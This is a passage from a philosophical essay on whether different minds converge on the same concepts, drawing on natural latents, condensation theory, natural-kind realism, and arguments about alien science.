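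Both of them seem to be right, because they mean different things by a good summary. Pressure, volume and temperature are *sufficient* for predicting the particle's position, because no other available data would improve the forecast. But the forecast is only that the particle could be anywhere in the container, and the container's volume and shape are enough for that without the pressure. When a target is unpredictable, every summary is sufficient for it, even an empty one. Wentworth concedes this for a more extreme target, the tenth most significant bit of the particle's position. An observer can only guess that bit, so no abstraction helps. Tishby and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring that Y not be independent of X.

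So the example shows that someone with a strange goal would have no better summary than the usual one. This is a weaker result than showing that they would need the usual one, but it is still worth something. A creature that cared only about the particle would fail at its goal rather than develop a rival physics of gases.

Soto then restated the position. An observer's sensors make a limited set of partitions available. Pressure, volume and temperature are natural because they retain nearly all the information in that set. An observer with different sensors would have a different set, and so might have different natural abstractions. Natural abstractions might also depend on goals, if they are defined as summaries for a particular variable rather than for everything the observer can track. Wentworth agreed that this all sounded right.

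He conceded less than it may seem. Physicists have long debated whether the large-scale states of thermodynamics are objective or only reflect human ignorance. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that these states are partly objective and partly subjective. They group a system's states by what an observer can measure, then divide the groups further until knowing the system's history would not improve predictions of the next group from the current one. What the observer can measure is subjective, but once that is given, the system's dynamics determine a unique grouping. Shalizi and Moore assume the goal of predicting one's own future observations, which is about as general as a goal can be.

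Goals also affect what observers keep, even when their sensors are the same. Suppose two observers have identical thermometers and pressure gauges, but one worries only that a gas cylinder will burst and the other only that it will burn someone's hand. The first will keep the pressure reading and the second the temperature. In Wentworth's view, each has thrown away part of a common summary. That is true, but so had the agents with one bit each, and they ended up with nothing in common. To get shared concepts from shared sensors, Wentworth needs a reason for observers to keep more than their immediate goals require. He offered one in the same conversation, based on goals that reward general intelligence.

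### Can one partition be useful for more things than another?

Soto developed the objection in the essay *Why does generalization work?*, arguing that nobody could justify an interest in pressure by looking only at the detailed states of the particles. People who call pressure a natural variable because it is closely related to temperature, or because it helps to predict whether a human can survive in a room, are assuming that temperature or survival is worth tracking.

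He adds that people are themselves large-scale patterns. A person can easily detect the pressure in a room, and that pressure can also kill them. He thinks both are true because the partition that separates a living person from a dead one shares a lot of information with the partition by pressure. The exact position of an electron is hard to detect and hardly ever kills anyone. The world therefore looks regular to people because the regularities they notice are the ones written in their own "partitional language". A universe that looks random to us might contain other observers who find it orderly.

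The obvious reply is that pressure is special, whatever one's goal, because it helps predict *many* things. A commenter on the gas conversation similarly suggested that the best concepts pick out parts of the world with surprisingly long reach. Soto answered that this fails combinatorially, because for any partition you can construct just as many others that it helps predict.

We can check this with the three fair bits. They have eight equally likely states, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. "Is the first bit a one?" is one of these splits. It carries no information about 18 of the others and roughly 0.19 bits about each of the remaining 16. These numbers are the same for all 35 splits, however contrived, because relabelling the states can turn any split into any other. So Soto's argument, which is the ugly duckling theorem applied to predictions instead of similarities,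 is right provided that all the states are equally likely and all the partitions count equally.

Several commenters objected that the physical world makes some groupings easier to detect than others. One imagined defining "red" as a random assortment of wavelengths, such as 505, 780 and 402 nanometres. A rough measurement is enough to recognise ordinary red, because its wavelengths form a continuous range. Recognising the scrambled version would require a long list and precise measurements, which take more physical resources. The commenter saw no reason to believe in a creature to whom 505 and 780 look like neighbours, even though one can be imagined.

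This is a good objection, because the relabelling leaves out the physical laws that relate wavelengths to each other. Light of 505 nanometres has nearly the same energy as light of 506, so most things that absorb one absorb the other. A relabelling that made scrambled red look simple would make the laws of absorption look very complicated. No laws relate the eight states of the bits, so relabelling them changes nothing.

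Another commenter pointed out that an observer has to be a pattern that lasts, which must rule out a great many partitions. Soto agrees that his alternative observers would need patterns that persist as the universe evolves. Someone else asked for a concrete example of two unrelated families of patterns in one universe, excluding the trivial case where the universe consists of two separate halves. Soto replied that this may be asking for too much, since having two independent halves is just what it means for the patterns to be unrelated. His position is then consistent, but it is a much weaker challenge to objective abstraction. If alien concepts require a part of the world that is independent of ours, his argument gives us no reason to expect them from something that lives in our part.

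### Fifty reports of one coin

Watanabe's theorem and Soto's combinatorial argument assume equal weights, and the example of the agents with one bit each assumes independent variables. Real variables are often far from independent. A tree with naked seeds almost always has wood without vessels, so a botanist who asks about the seeds and a carpenter who asks about the wood have good reason to keep the same fact. In the example of the agents, if the first two bits agreed 90% of the time, the agents' summaries would share 0.53 bits of information instead of none.

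With more variables, different targets can lead to exactly the same concept. Suppose a hundred witnesses each report how a fair coin landed. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Fifty agents who can't see the coin all hear the first fifty reports, and each has to predict a different one of the other fifty. They should all keep the same summary, which is how many of those first fifty witnesses said heads. Wentworth's natural latents are an attempt to say in general when this happens.

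A defender of the telos argument can still point out that all fifty targets are of the same kind. An agent who wanted to know which of the witnesses they had already heard were unreliable would have to remember who said what, not just the number of heads. So the summary still depends on a choice of what matters, as Tishby and colleagues said it must. But that choice can vary a great deal without changing the summary, and how much it can vary depends on how often the same information appears in different places in the world.

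## The case that the world fixes the concepts

Fifty agents with different targets could share a summary because the way one coin landed had affected every report. Realists about concepts think the world contains many such facts and that good concepts track them.

### Natural properties and clusters

David Lewis gave the boldest version of this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He thought that a few properties, such as mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, so two things that share one are alike whatever anyone thinks or wants. Every other property is more natural the shorter its definition in a language whose basic words name those few. On this measure, green is more natural than grue even for people who have a short word for grue.

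If Lewis is right, the world supplies the weights that Watanabe's theorem leaves open. But they are of little use to a botanist. Definitions of "conifer" and "the oak or the larch" in terms of mass and charge would both be extremely long, and nobody can calculate which would be longer.

Richard Boyd, who worked out his view in the 1980s and 1990s, started from kinds like species instead. He held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Most conifers have needles, resin, naked seeds and wood without vessels, because they inherited the whole set from common ancestors. Boyd doesn't require every member of a kind to have every property, so a larch is still a conifer though it drops its needles, and so is a yew though it has no resin ducts. The mechanism explains why a few of these properties are a good guide to the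 rest. No such mechanism links the oak to the larch, beyond what makes all trees alike.

Boyd claims less than Lewis, because he accepted that a kind is natural relative to a discipline. Several mechanisms can act on the same trees. Descent makes conifers resemble each other, while cold, dry winters favour tough evergreen leaves in plants with different ancestors. On Boyd's view, a landscaper could reasonably prefer one cluster and a botanist another. To show that the world fixes concepts for everyone, a realist needs to explain why two minds that work differently must still have something in common.

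### Two minds with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out to prove when this happens. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned to predict the same observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be the states of two distant places. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values. But each explains the observations with hidden, or *latent*, variables, and these could be completely different. (The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, in which two theories agree on every testable prediction and have nothing else in common.) Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. She must be sure of this without knowing how Bob thinks.

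Two conditions matter. A latent L satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L).

In other words, L accounts for everything that the two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell require this of both agents' latents. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each part is enough to determine it:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any region, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region tells you almost nothing more about the state of another.

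The theorem is that Alice can be sure of her translation if and only if her latent is natural. Suppose it is natural, so that you could calculate it from X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Bob's latent mediates, so once you know it, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The answer calculated from X₁ then gives no further information about the answer calculated from X₂. But these are the same answer, and a quantity gives no information about itself only if you already know it. So Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

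The other direction follows from Alice having no control over Bob's choice of latent. He might use X₁, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might equally well use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain far more information than Alice's. Her natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least the same information. It is also the largest redundant variable. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, and they differ only in how their values are labeled.

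An exact natural latent exists only when the two parts always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent. Two bits that agree 90% of the time have a lot in common, but they have no exact natural latent, because you can't recover anything about one from the other with certainty. These conditions are hardly ever met outside mathematics, so the argument that the world fixes the concepts depends heavily on what happens when they hold only approximately.

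### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias mediates exactly between the first 500 flips and the second 500. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias, with a typical error of about √(0.25/500), or 0.02, for a nearly fair coin and less for a lopsided one. So the two halves give nearly the same estimate.

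Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits. Let m be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Bob's latent, and let r be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after you see only one part. Then

H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r,

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to only a small error in the translation.

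In one of their examples, Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median of a run of heads and tails is whichever came up more often, so the two medians will nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half. If every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty about one median after seeing the other batch is 0.058 bits on average. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03 either way, there is a 6% chance that the bias lies that close to one half, and in that case about one bit of uncertainty remains. By the theorem, any latent that mediates exactly between the batches, including the bias, determines Carol's median to within 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the median follows exactly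 from the batch Carol calculated it from.

Carol's median is easy to recover, but it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. The exact bias captures what they share, but 500 flips are too few to determine its tenth decimal place. The rough calculation below, for two halves of 500 flips each, considers the cases in between.

| Summary of the bias | Size of the summary | Uncertainty about it after one half | Information the halves still share given the summary |
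|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below one half | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Which tenth it lies in | 3.3 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Which hundredth it lies in | 6.6 bits | 2.8 bits | Almost none |

A coarse summary is nearly redundant but mediates badly, while a fine one mediates well but is less redundant. With more flips, the errors in redundancy and mediation can both be small at once, which explains why Wentworth likes examples with very large numbers of molecules.

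### A genome nobody had read

A natural latent can be something that no one has observed. Suppose a naturalist who has never heard of DNA compares two oak woods a hundred miles apart. The trees are alike in their leaf lobes, acorn shape, wood grain and many other details, and acorns from one wood grow into trees with the same features in the soil of the other. The naturalist can infer that oaks carry something that varies little from tree to tree and explains these similarities, without knowing its chemistry. Gregor Mendel similarly inferred discrete hereditary factors from counts of pea plants in 1866.

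The part of the genome that the whole species shares comes close to being a natural latent. Almost every living cell of any one oak contains it, so it is redundant. Someone who knows it learns little about one wood from studying the other, though they may learn something, since both woods may have had the same dry summer. In Boyd's account, a mechanism also explains why the properties occur together, and because they do, a few of them are enough to identify the kind.

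This example also shows that a latent's redundancy depends on which observations count. A geneticist can recover the genome from a leaf's molecules but not from its shape. For a naturalist with only a hand lens, the natural latent between the two woods is much smaller, roughly the visible traits of the species. Both are right about the oaks, but they are explaining different observations.

### Where goals come back in

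Neither mediation nor redundancy is defined in terms of a goal. Tishby and colleagues' method requires the user to name a target Y, whereas here each part of the world serves as the target for the other. Even if Alice wants to fell the oaks and Bob wants to protect them, her latent will still be a function of his. A natural latent is the least that any full explanation of the two parts must contain, and this makes it special whatever anyone wants. This directly answers the claim that concepts are good or bad only relative to a goal.

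But not everyone needs a full explanation. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latents to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, because people who build a model usually aim for that. A landscaper who only has to hide a house doesn't need to explain why two distant woods grow the same acorns. The agents who each had to predict a different fair bit are an even simpler case. Their bits are independent, so they have nothing in common to explain, and the only natural latent between them is a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't restrict what these agents keep, and their goals determine all of it.

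Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts, an assumption that Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. Suppose two newspapers both accurately report the result of a football match and the day's rainfall, which are unrelated. If X₁ is one newspaper and X₂ is the other, the natural latent consists of the result and the rainfall, because either paper alone gives both. If X₁ is both papers' match reports and X₂ is both papers' rainfall figures, the parts share no information, and the natural latent is again a constant. The natural latent changes with the division, even though the newspapers and everyone's predictions stay the same.

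Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time, although their proof doesn't require this. Dividing the world this way is a sensible default for any creature with a body, which has to use what it observes here and now to predict what will happen elsewhere or later. A critic may reply that this default reflects what such creatures need, so the division already depends on a very general goal. That seems right, but a goal shared by every creature with a body would not make their concepts differ much.

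The tolerance for error also brings goals back in, though less obviously, because an average number of bits doesn't reflect what is at stake. If a fire alarm sounds on one day in a thousand, learning whether it sounds today provides only 0.011 bits on average, about a fifth of the error in Carol's medians. Two agents could therefore have latents that match to within 0.05 bits even though one of them doesn't distinguish days with a fire from days without. Whether their concepts are "approximately the same" depends a good deal on how much a fire matters to whoever is judging.

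The theorem also doesn't show that Bob has thought of everything he could in principle work out from his latent. If his latent is the complete state of one oak wood, it determines the oak genome, but Bob may never have distinguished the genome from the rest of the wood. Working out the genome could also be impractical. For example, the product of two very large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

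Wentworth and Lorell try to close this gap by appealing to efficiency. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict some observations from others, and can pass only limited information from one stage to the next, should often represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should often track it. They present both points as intuitive expectations and say that the convergence of minds wasn't their main question. Both expectations apply to systems with certain needs, though a great many systems have those needs.

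Another piece of evidence is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. To do this, a baby must already have narrowed down what the word could plausibly mean, so people seem to share many concepts before they share a language. But babies also share a body plan and a set of needs with the adults who teach them, so this doesn't show whether the shared concepts come from the world or from those shared bodies and needs.

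*3C's*, a guide to turning everyday concepts into mathematics, treats showing that many minds will recognise a given pattern as a separate task. Its example is purpose itself. For thousands of years people have seen that a heron's parts work together to keep it alive, although most were wrong about what had shaped it. The guide tentatively suggests that they were noticing many improbable features that all point in the same direction. If so, telos is a pattern in the world that very different observers can find. This would be awkward for anyone who uses telos to argue that no concept picks out such a pattern.

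### Condensation

Real observers have many concepts at once, and some are broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up. Putting material shared by several answers in its own notebook reduces the text fetched when a visitor asks several of those questions together. For example, someone who asks about both fluid mechanics and animal populations gets the chapter on differential equations once instead of twice. The notebooks stand for latent variables, and the tags show which questions each variable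 helps to answer.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin flip determines the topic, either animals or tools. Three words follow, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. That makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three arrangements.

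| Arrangement of the notebooks | Question about word 1 | Question about words 1 and 2 | Question about all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored in full | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored once for words 2 and 3, word 1 in full | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic stored once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row is the best any arrangement can do, because it equals the information in the answers. Eisenstat proves that when two systems of latents both come close to the best possible score on every set of questions, they must contain roughly the same concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain the exact version: if both systems are perfect, each latent in one, together with all the broader latents above it, is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa. They also show that the agreement between two natural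 latents is a special case of this result. To turn a natural latent into a perfect condensation, you put it in a notebook that has every tag and give each part of the world its own notebook for the remaining details.

A purpose enters this theory at the start, in the list of questions. Eisenstat calls the answers "given variables", and Demski thinks it best to read them as "questions of interest to us". A desk with a different list might need different notebooks. The table also shows that a visitor who only ever asks about one word needs two bits under every arrangement, so a separate notebook for the topic is useful only because somebody might ask about several words together. Demski regards this assumption as important to Eisenstat's results but difficult to justify except by those results.

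In the best case, how often visitors ask each question doesn't matter, because a single arrangement uses the least text for every question. This counts in favour of realism. Two desks could serve very different crowds and still need the same notebooks, as long as they worked from the same list. But the best case isn't always available, even approximately. Where it isn't, a notebook that saves text for some visitors may require more for others, so whoever arranges the shelves has to know which visitors to expect.

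Kirchner ran into the choice of questions in practice. He scored features from small language models, using positions in a text as the given variables: the first word, the second word, and so on. For the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time there was a" often fills the first seven places, he found features that saved bits. For random passages from the web he found none. He doesn't conclude that ordinary text has no concepts in common, since "the seventh word" of a random passage is not a unit that means anything. Dividing the text into phrases might have given a different result. (He hadn't yet tested Eisenstat's main claim, that two high-scoring systems will agree.)

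According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory "too objective" and would like to explain how agents can share concepts without supposing that there is a universally correct set. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because where its conditions hold, the given variables determine a correct set of latents, apart from relabelling. In a later essay, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski says that both theories assume agents agree that certain variables exist, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive a much larger stock of shared concepts from them. Shalizi and Moore's account of thermodynamics similarly takes some variables as given and derives further concepts from them.

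### Objections from physics

Philosophers of physics have found complications even in the gas, the realist's main example. To define the entropy of a gas in Ludwig Boltzmann's way, physicists count the detailed states that look the same on a large scale. Since positions and velocities vary continuously, there are infinitely many such states, and physicists must first divide them into cells. The laws of motion don't specify the cells. A critic can conclude that the large-scale variables depend on a choice, called *coarse-graining*, that different observers could make differently.

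Natural latents survive this objection fairly well. Making the cells larger or smaller only adds a constant to the entropy of a given gas. Besides, Wentworth and Lorell start by dividing the gas into regions and looking for what the regions have in common, not by sorting its states. Someone could sort the states by the exact position of one marked molecule, but only the region containing the molecule reveals that position, so the sorting fails the redundancy condition. Temperature meets the condition if the regions aren't too small, and even a cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to fix the temperature to within roughly a twentieth of a degree. An observer who divides the gas into cubic micrometres and one who divides it into litres will find the same latent, as long as the gas is in equilibrium.

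Temperature also has no single physical basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but light has a temperature too, and it contains no molecules. This would be a problem for a theory that identified temperature with molecular motion, but it is an advantage for natural latents because the functions f₁ and f₂ can differ. In a furnace at equilibrium, one observer can work out the temperature from the speeds of the gas molecules and another from the colours of the light.

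Critics add that mechanics alone doesn't explain why gases settle down as they do. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so many physicists also assume that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. The behaviour of the gas then does depend on the history of the universe as well as on the gas, but Alice and Bob share that history whatever their purposes are.

The relations between theories at different scales are a more serious difficulty. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, has argued that one theory often doesn't turn smoothly into another as some quantity shrinks. For example, sunlight makes a bright curve on the bottom of a cup. Ray optics predicts that the curve is infinitely bright, but it actually has fine fringes, and physicists need ideas from both ray and wave optics to understand them. A similar difficulty arises with gravity, which Newton treated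 as a force that acts instantly across space and Einstein treated as the curvature of spacetime. Samuel Fletcher has shown that whether Einstein's theory reduces to Newton's depends on which quantities the approximation should preserve. If physics is a patchwork like this, there may be no single ontology for all minds to converge on.

The theorem, though, requires only that theories make the same predictions about some observations, not that they join smoothly. For example, a Newtonian can calculate the Sun's mass from the size and period of either the Earth's orbit or Jupiter's, and will get nearly the same answer. Apart from the small pulls of the planets on each other, the Sun's mass also accounts for what the two orbits have in common. So if an Einsteinian predicts the same orbits and fully explains what they have in common, the latents of that explanation must determine the same number,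 even though they involve no forces.

But the theories disagree slightly about Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the theorem doesn't apply to predictions on which they differ. Wentworth and Lorell can therefore guarantee that a number will survive a change of theory, but not that Newton's concept of mass will survive with everything he believed about it. A mind that worked at a completely different scale might not even observe orbits.

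The objection has more force where no clear boundary separates one scale from the next. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) mentions the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to line up with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large regions of aligned magnets, which contain smaller islands of the same shapes. Physicists have more than one scheme for choosing coarse variables to summarise this pattern. It is still an open question what Eisenstat's theorem implies about how two such schemes relate. His theory gives a partial answer in a simpler case, a random walk that observers divide into shorter and shorter stretches of time. If two observers cut the walk at different points, a few of one observer's variables will approximately determine each of the other's, but the variables won't match one to one. The observers could therefore translate what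 they know without having the same concepts.

The remaining objection is that observation is never neutral. A thermometer takes a little heat from the bath it measures, although the loss is negligible at everyday scales. The choice of instruments matters more. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and neural networks that learn from human photographs inherit that choice. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for a particle that their theory predicted. The theorem doesn't answer this objection because it assumes agreement about the observations, and two creatures with entirely different senses might not meet that condition.

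The realist can still argue from redundancy that such creatures could share some concepts. A bat finds a moth by sound and a nightjar finds it by sight. The moth's position affects both the echoes and the light, so both hunters can form a concept of where the moth is, though neither could predict the other's sensations. The colour of the moth's wings doesn't affect the echoes, so the nightjar could never teach it to a bat that had only its hearing.

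## The case that different goals lead to the same concepts

The bat and the nightjar live in the same environment, but they also share a goal, because both want to eat the moth. A realist explains their shared concept by the moth itself. Someone who thinks that concepts depend on goals can instead explain it by the shared goal, since a cow in the same field also has eyes and ears but has no use for knowing where the moth is.

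On this middle position, concepts depend on purposes, but purposes overlap so much that creatures with little else in common end up with many of the same concepts. Its defenders need to explain this overlap, and they have given several explanations that cover very different ranges of creatures.

### What survivors need

The 2023 comment about telos attributes the overlap to selection, which favours processes that keep themselves going. This effect is plausible. Suppose two kinds of process start in equal numbers, and one loses 1% of its members a year while the other loses 10%. After fifty years, about 99% of those left belong to the longer-lasting kind. But the same calculation applies to boulders, which last without modelling anything, so the argument covers only things that last by sensing their surroundings and responding to them. Such things do seem to share needs, such as finding energy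 and avoiding damage. Alignment researchers call the general pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different final goals often require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and information.

But creatures can survive in very different ways. A swift has to judge the speed and distance of insects in flight. A tapeworm lives surrounded by food and has neither eyes nor a gut. Although both descend from an unbroken line of survivors, what an animal has to tell apart depends on how it lives. Survival should therefore produce much more agreement between animals that live in similar ways, like the bat and the nightjar, than between either of them and a tapeworm.

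Octopuses and mammals evolved camera-like eyes separately. An eye that forms an image is useful only if the animal responds to edges and positions, so the eyes are some evidence that octopuses and mammals make a few of the same distinctions. Some people have also taken them as a sign that evolution elsewhere would arrive at something like human science. Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, thinks this argument is far too weak. He considers such convergence rare and limited to bodies, and he fairly objects that the step from eyes to physics rests on an analogy.

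Nor does selection always give a creature a stake in its own survival. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, because what had to persist was the line of descent. A thermostat lasts because people want warm rooms, and it has no need to detect threats to itself. The pressure on an artefact comes from its makers' goals, which is why the commenter hesitated to draw conclusions from machines that people have shaped. (It is also a further question whether selection favours accurate categories or merely profitable ones, which researchers have studied with evolutionary simulations.)

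### Counting machines

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, relies on scarcity instead. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argues that people could converse with cooperative aliens because both would think in similar ways. He calls his arguments "very weak", but he offers an experiment for one of them.

His argument from economy starts from the premise that every mind has limited space, time and materials. Suppose a scene has fifty features. They form about a quadrillion subsets, so a creature that remembered each scene as a whole would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. It has to find objects, the parts that stay together from one scene to the next. To act well, it also has to find the few features that predict what its actions will do, which is roughly what people mean by causes. And it has to divide hard problems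 into smaller goals to make any progress on them. These concepts exist because they are useful, as the telos argument says, but they are useful because every creature has limited resources.

This makes it plausible that any capable mind divides the world into objects, but it doesn't settle which ones. The botanist and the landscaper both think in terms of objects with properties, yet they sort the trees differently.

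The argument from sparseness starts from an experiment. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over, which is a rudimentary form of counting. A machine that counted in a slightly different way would have to be so much more complicated that anything searching from the simple towards the complex would find ordinary counting first.

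His explanation is that there are very few short sets of rules, so they can't produce many slightly different results. Ordinary arithmetic is likewise hard to alter. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and you have only renamed the numbers. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 becomes 0, and 4 plus 5 makes 3.

Minsky says that systems of this second sort are useless for keeping track of real things. But clocks use one, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Someone who reads clocks still needs ordinary numbers to say how many days have passed, so the example doesn't undermine the case for ordinary counting. But it suggests that what counts as a rival to an idea depends on the job, and Minsky partly concedes this when he says that whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want to use them for.

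The argument has two larger gaps. First, the Turing-machine format determines which machines come early in the list, just as the choice of basic colour words determines whether "green" or "grue" is simpler. Second, he works through only one idea, arithmetic. He suspects that objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but most everyday concepts clearly aren't. "Conifer" has many close neighbours that are hardly more complicated, such as "conifer that keeps its needles", so if sparseness explains a shared core of concepts, that core is small.

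### One world, many sciences

Rescher's *Extraterrestrial Science*, a chapter in the same 1985 collection, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Rescher argues that any science results from an interaction between nature and the beings who inquire into it, so their bodies, senses and societies shape it too. He was attacking what he called the "one world, one science" argument, that aliens live under the same laws of nature as people do and so would arrive at the same science. The astronomer Carl Sagan, among others, made this argument. *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, identifies the questionable step, which is to infer that everyone must discover the laws of nature because those laws hold everywhere.

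Rescher's *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987) argues that alien science could differ from ours in its formulation, subject matter and concepts. In one of its examples, jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects might compare amounts without ever counting, and their geometry might describe how soft shapes connect, with no fixed lengths.

Differences in formulation weaken the middle position least. In the 1920s physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one using waves and the other using matrices (tables of numbers). Swartz imagines two civilisations that each invented only one of these kinds of mathematics, and doubts that either would recognise the other's messages as mathematics. He also points out that Newtonian mechanics need not take mass as basic, because nineteenth-century physicists found ways to define its unit from those of length and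 time. Such differences are obstacles for anyone listening for radio messages. But Erwin Schrödinger showed in 1926 that the two versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent, and a physicist who defines mass in terms of other quantities still has the concept. Two such civilisations could therefore have a great deal in common without discovering it for centuries.

Rescher's argument is stronger when it concerns subject matter, because the laws of nature don't determine which phenomena anyone studies. Even if aliens built the same machines as we do, they wouldn't have to study the same things. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that alien technology might develop without any theory behind it. On Earth, smiths made steel for more than two thousand years before anyone understood the role of carbon.

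Swartz goes further and thinks aliens are about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. He grants that Gottfried Leibniz invented the calculus independently, but replies that Leibniz did not also invent mechanics, and that nobody before Newton imagined that a falling object also attracts the Earth. This exaggerates Newton's isolation. Robert Hooke had proposed in 1674 that all heavenly bodies attract each other, whereas nobody but Beethoven was close to writing the "Waldstein" sonata.

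Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of ideas in mind. Minsky is talking about the simplest ones, and admits that he may be right only about the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and control of their surroundings. Chemistry and mechanics come much later, so aliens might share the concepts of objects, causes and numbers with people but have an unrecognisable chemistry, which would be a case of weak convergence.

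The jellyfish, however, challenge even the simple ideas. Minsky would say that they too must budget their time and energy, and so must keep accounts. But a creature can keep accounts without using numbers, simply by having more or less of something, as a tank holds more or less water. Scarcity gives it a reason to track amounts, but it will need to count only if there are separate things around that it has some reason to tell apart.

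### Categories that serve the neighbours

In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2015) proposes reserving the term "natural kind" for only the categories that sciences with different interests would share.

She reaches this view by rejecting two simpler ones. Realists hold that nature has its own kinds, independent of people, and that scientists have discovered many of them. But what scientists want to predict and explain affects how they classify. She cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about how fast reactions go, they might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight instead of by atomic number alone. It would then be remarkable luck if human interests had led scientists to nature's own kinds. The second view is that natural kinds are whatever groups serve our purposes. In that case, if people had cared only about picking out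 three ceiling fans and a certain geranium, those four things would have been a natural kind, which she thinks nobody can accept.

On her own account, natural kinds correspond to categories that serve both actual inquirers and *neighbouring agents* well, where neighbouring agents are possible inquirers whose aims and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. A category has to serve most of these agents well, but it doesn't have to be the best one for each of them. The name "bottleneck" comes from the picture of many purposes flowing into the same few categories, like liquid into the neck of a bottle.

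Whether there are any such categories depends on the world, and she gives two reasons why there are. First, properties come in clusters, as Boyd said, so inquirers who care about different properties of an animal will often be studying properties from the same cluster and will draw the same category boundary. Second, some things have many uses. Neurons contribute to very different behaviour in snails and seals, so biologists who have no question in common may still need the category "neuron". This second reason, which has no counterpart in Boyd, explains how a category can suit many goals even when the things in it differ in countless ways.

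Franklin-Hall counts only epistemic aims, which means representing the world accurately, predicting it and explaining it. The landscaper's wish to hide a house doesn't count, and neither does a kosher butcher's need to separate clean animals from unclean ones. This restriction keeps out the geranium, but the telos argument is about goals of every sort, and she reaches agreement partly by leaving most of them out. She can't use the survival argument to bring the others back in, because staying alive isn't an epistemic aim.

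Different epistemic aims sometimes call for different categories. For some immune system genes, one person's version can be closer to a chimpanzee's than to another person's. Tooth wear depends on diet and surroundings, so animals of different species that feed in the same place can have more similarly worn teeth than members of one species that live apart. A scientist who studied only those genes, or only tooth wear, would have little use for species. Franklin-Hall replies that one unusual inquirer doesn't matter if the category still serves most neighbouring inquirers.

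Her account therefore depends on who the neighbours are, and she says that people decide this. We judge how similar two inquirers are, and we set how similar they must be to count as neighbours. An inquirer with all our aims except an interest in wombats is close to us, while one who cares only about the relative speeds of animals is far away. She thinks people can see this as easily as they can see that an ellipse is more like a circle than a square is. That may be true in the wombat case. But her definition can't settle whether a very strange inquirer's goals overlap with ours enough for it to share our concepts, because it guarantees only that neighbours share natural kinds, and we still have to decide whether that inquirer is a neighbour.

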